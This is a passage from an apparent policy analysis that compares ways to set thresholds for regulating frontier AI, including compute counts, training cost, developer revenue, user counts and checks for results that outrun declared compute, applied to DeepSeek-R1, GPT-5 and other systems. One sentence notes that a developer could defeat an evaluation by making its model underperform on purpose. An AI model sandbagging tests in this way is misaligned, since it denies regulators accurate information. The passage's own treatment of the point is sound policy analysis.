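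However, cost has an advantage for newer training methods that Erben and colleagues don't mention. If a company runs 10,000 H100 chips for 60 days of reinforcement learning, the number of operations may vary fourfold with utilisation, but at $2 per chip per hour the bill is $28.8 million either way. That bill includes the chips that generate rollouts as well as those that update the model.

The same applies to synthetic data from another company's closed model. A developer that buys 100 billion tokens at $5 per million knows that it paid $500,000, but it can only guess how many operations were used to generate them. The price probably also covers part of the cost of training the closed model, which European compute rules leave out.

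But measuring cost doesn't solve the problem of distillation. At Heim and Koessler's prices, fine-tuning R1's 32-billion-parameter student cost only about $1,000 in compute. Most of the student's ability came from work that Alibaba and DeepSeek had already paid for, and DeepSeek released R1 for free.

### Revenue, research spending and users

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers instead of models. Such a law would apply to companies with high revenue or research spending and cover how they develop and use AI in general. The writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind also mention this option, because it avoids arguments over which kinds of compute to count. California already applies its heavier duties based on both a revenue test and a compute threshold.

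A regulator can identify these companies from their accounts before they train a model. The rules can then apply to a company's small distilled models, models it uses only internally, and models it updates every day. They would also apply to a company whose newest model was better than the previous one but took less compute to train.

A threshold based on a company's revenue or research spending would miss a small company with a strong model. DeepSeek probably didn't meet a $500 million revenue test when it released R1, and a company of almost any size could have paid to fine-tune the smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Research spending is also hard to define, since a company could record the same chips as an expense for research or for serving customers, or move a project into a separate firm.

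Supporters can reply that small companies mostly build on models from large ones, so the most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in a company that the rules already cover. This is plausible for distillation, but covering the large company doesn't help if the small one removes the original developer's safeguards. The Commission's power to designate individual models could close part of this gap. A law could also do so by covering any developer that meets either a financial test or a compute test. Anthropic's federal proposal requires both, so it would cover fewer companies.

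Some rules count a model's users instead of its training operations. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Heim and Koessler suggest combining user counts with compute to find the most widely used models. However, nobody knows the number of users before release, and an open model's developer may never know it.

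*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested, calls thresholds imperfect but necessary. It doesn't settle on one measure, but recommends that lawmakers allow for changing the measure as well as the cutoff. A regulator could then switch from compute to test scores or spending without a new law.

### Results that are too good for the declared compute

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators look for underreported compute by questioning developers whose models perform much better than their declared compute would suggest. Scaling laws predict loss from compute, and other studies predict test scores from loss, so a regulator could work backwards from a model's scores to the compute it probably took, without access to the company's confidential information.

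Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from scores is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If a developer declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the method estimated 2 × 10²⁵, the two figures would differ by a factor of 2.5, which is little more than the method's average error. A fivefold or tenfold difference would be a better reason to investigate.

R1 would probably have produced a gap of that size. If its reasoning training had the same effect as o1's, R1 would have looked like a model trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times its actual total. DeepSeek's figures appear to be accurate, so investigators would have found a new training method rather than false reporting, and a regulator would want to know about that too. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 would also have stood out, because it scored higher than GPT-4o in science with between a third and an eleventh of the compute, depending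 on which estimate of GPT-4o's compute is right.

In Europe, much of the necessary information should already exist, because Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document training compute and supply the figures on request, even for models below the systemic-risk threshold. The regulator would still need to test the model or collect reliable public scores.

A developer could defeat the check by making its model do badly on the test, and leaked test questions could make an ordinary model look suspicious. These errors matter less if the only consequence is a request for information. The choice of comparison models matters more. If regulators compared each new model with recent reasoning models, R1 would no longer look unusual. They would need to keep an older set of models for comparison to see how much the newer methods had added.

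### Four systems under each proposal

The table shows how each proposal would have applied to AlphaGo Zero, DeepSeek-R1, R1's 32-billion-parameter student and GPT-5 when each was released. It leaves out the requirement that a model be general-purpose, which would exclude AlphaGo Zero in Europe and California. AlphaGo Zero took about as much compute as GPT-3 three years later, so it was probably among the largest training runs of 2017.

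The weighted count gives reinforcement learning a weight of 80 and has a threshold of 10²⁵. The cost threshold is $7 million for computing alone, and the developer test is set at $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue. The capability index covers language, science and mathematics, and selects models close to the best of their time. The student's result on the developer test depends on whether the regulator holds Alibaba or DeepSeek responsible.

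| Proposal | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1 | R1's student | GPT-5 | When, and on what data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted count, for comparison | No | No | No | Probably | Before training, from planned compute |
| Weighted count | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably | Before training, from planned compute for each method |
| A tenth of the largest known run | Probably | No, narrowly | No, narrowly | Unclear | Before training, from planned compute and competitors' disclosures |
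| Top 10 to 20 by compute | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | After competitors report their totals |
| Capability index | No, it can't take the tests | Yes | Depends on the tests | Yes | After training, from test scores |
| Training cost | No | No, unless staff and experiments count | No | Probably | Before training, from budgets; afterwards, from bills |
| Developer's revenue | Yes, through Google | Probably not | Yes for Alibaba, probably not for DeepSeek | Yes | Before training, from yearly accounts |
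| Performance too good for declared compute | No, it can't take the tests | Yes | Yes | Possibly | After training, from test scores and declared compute |
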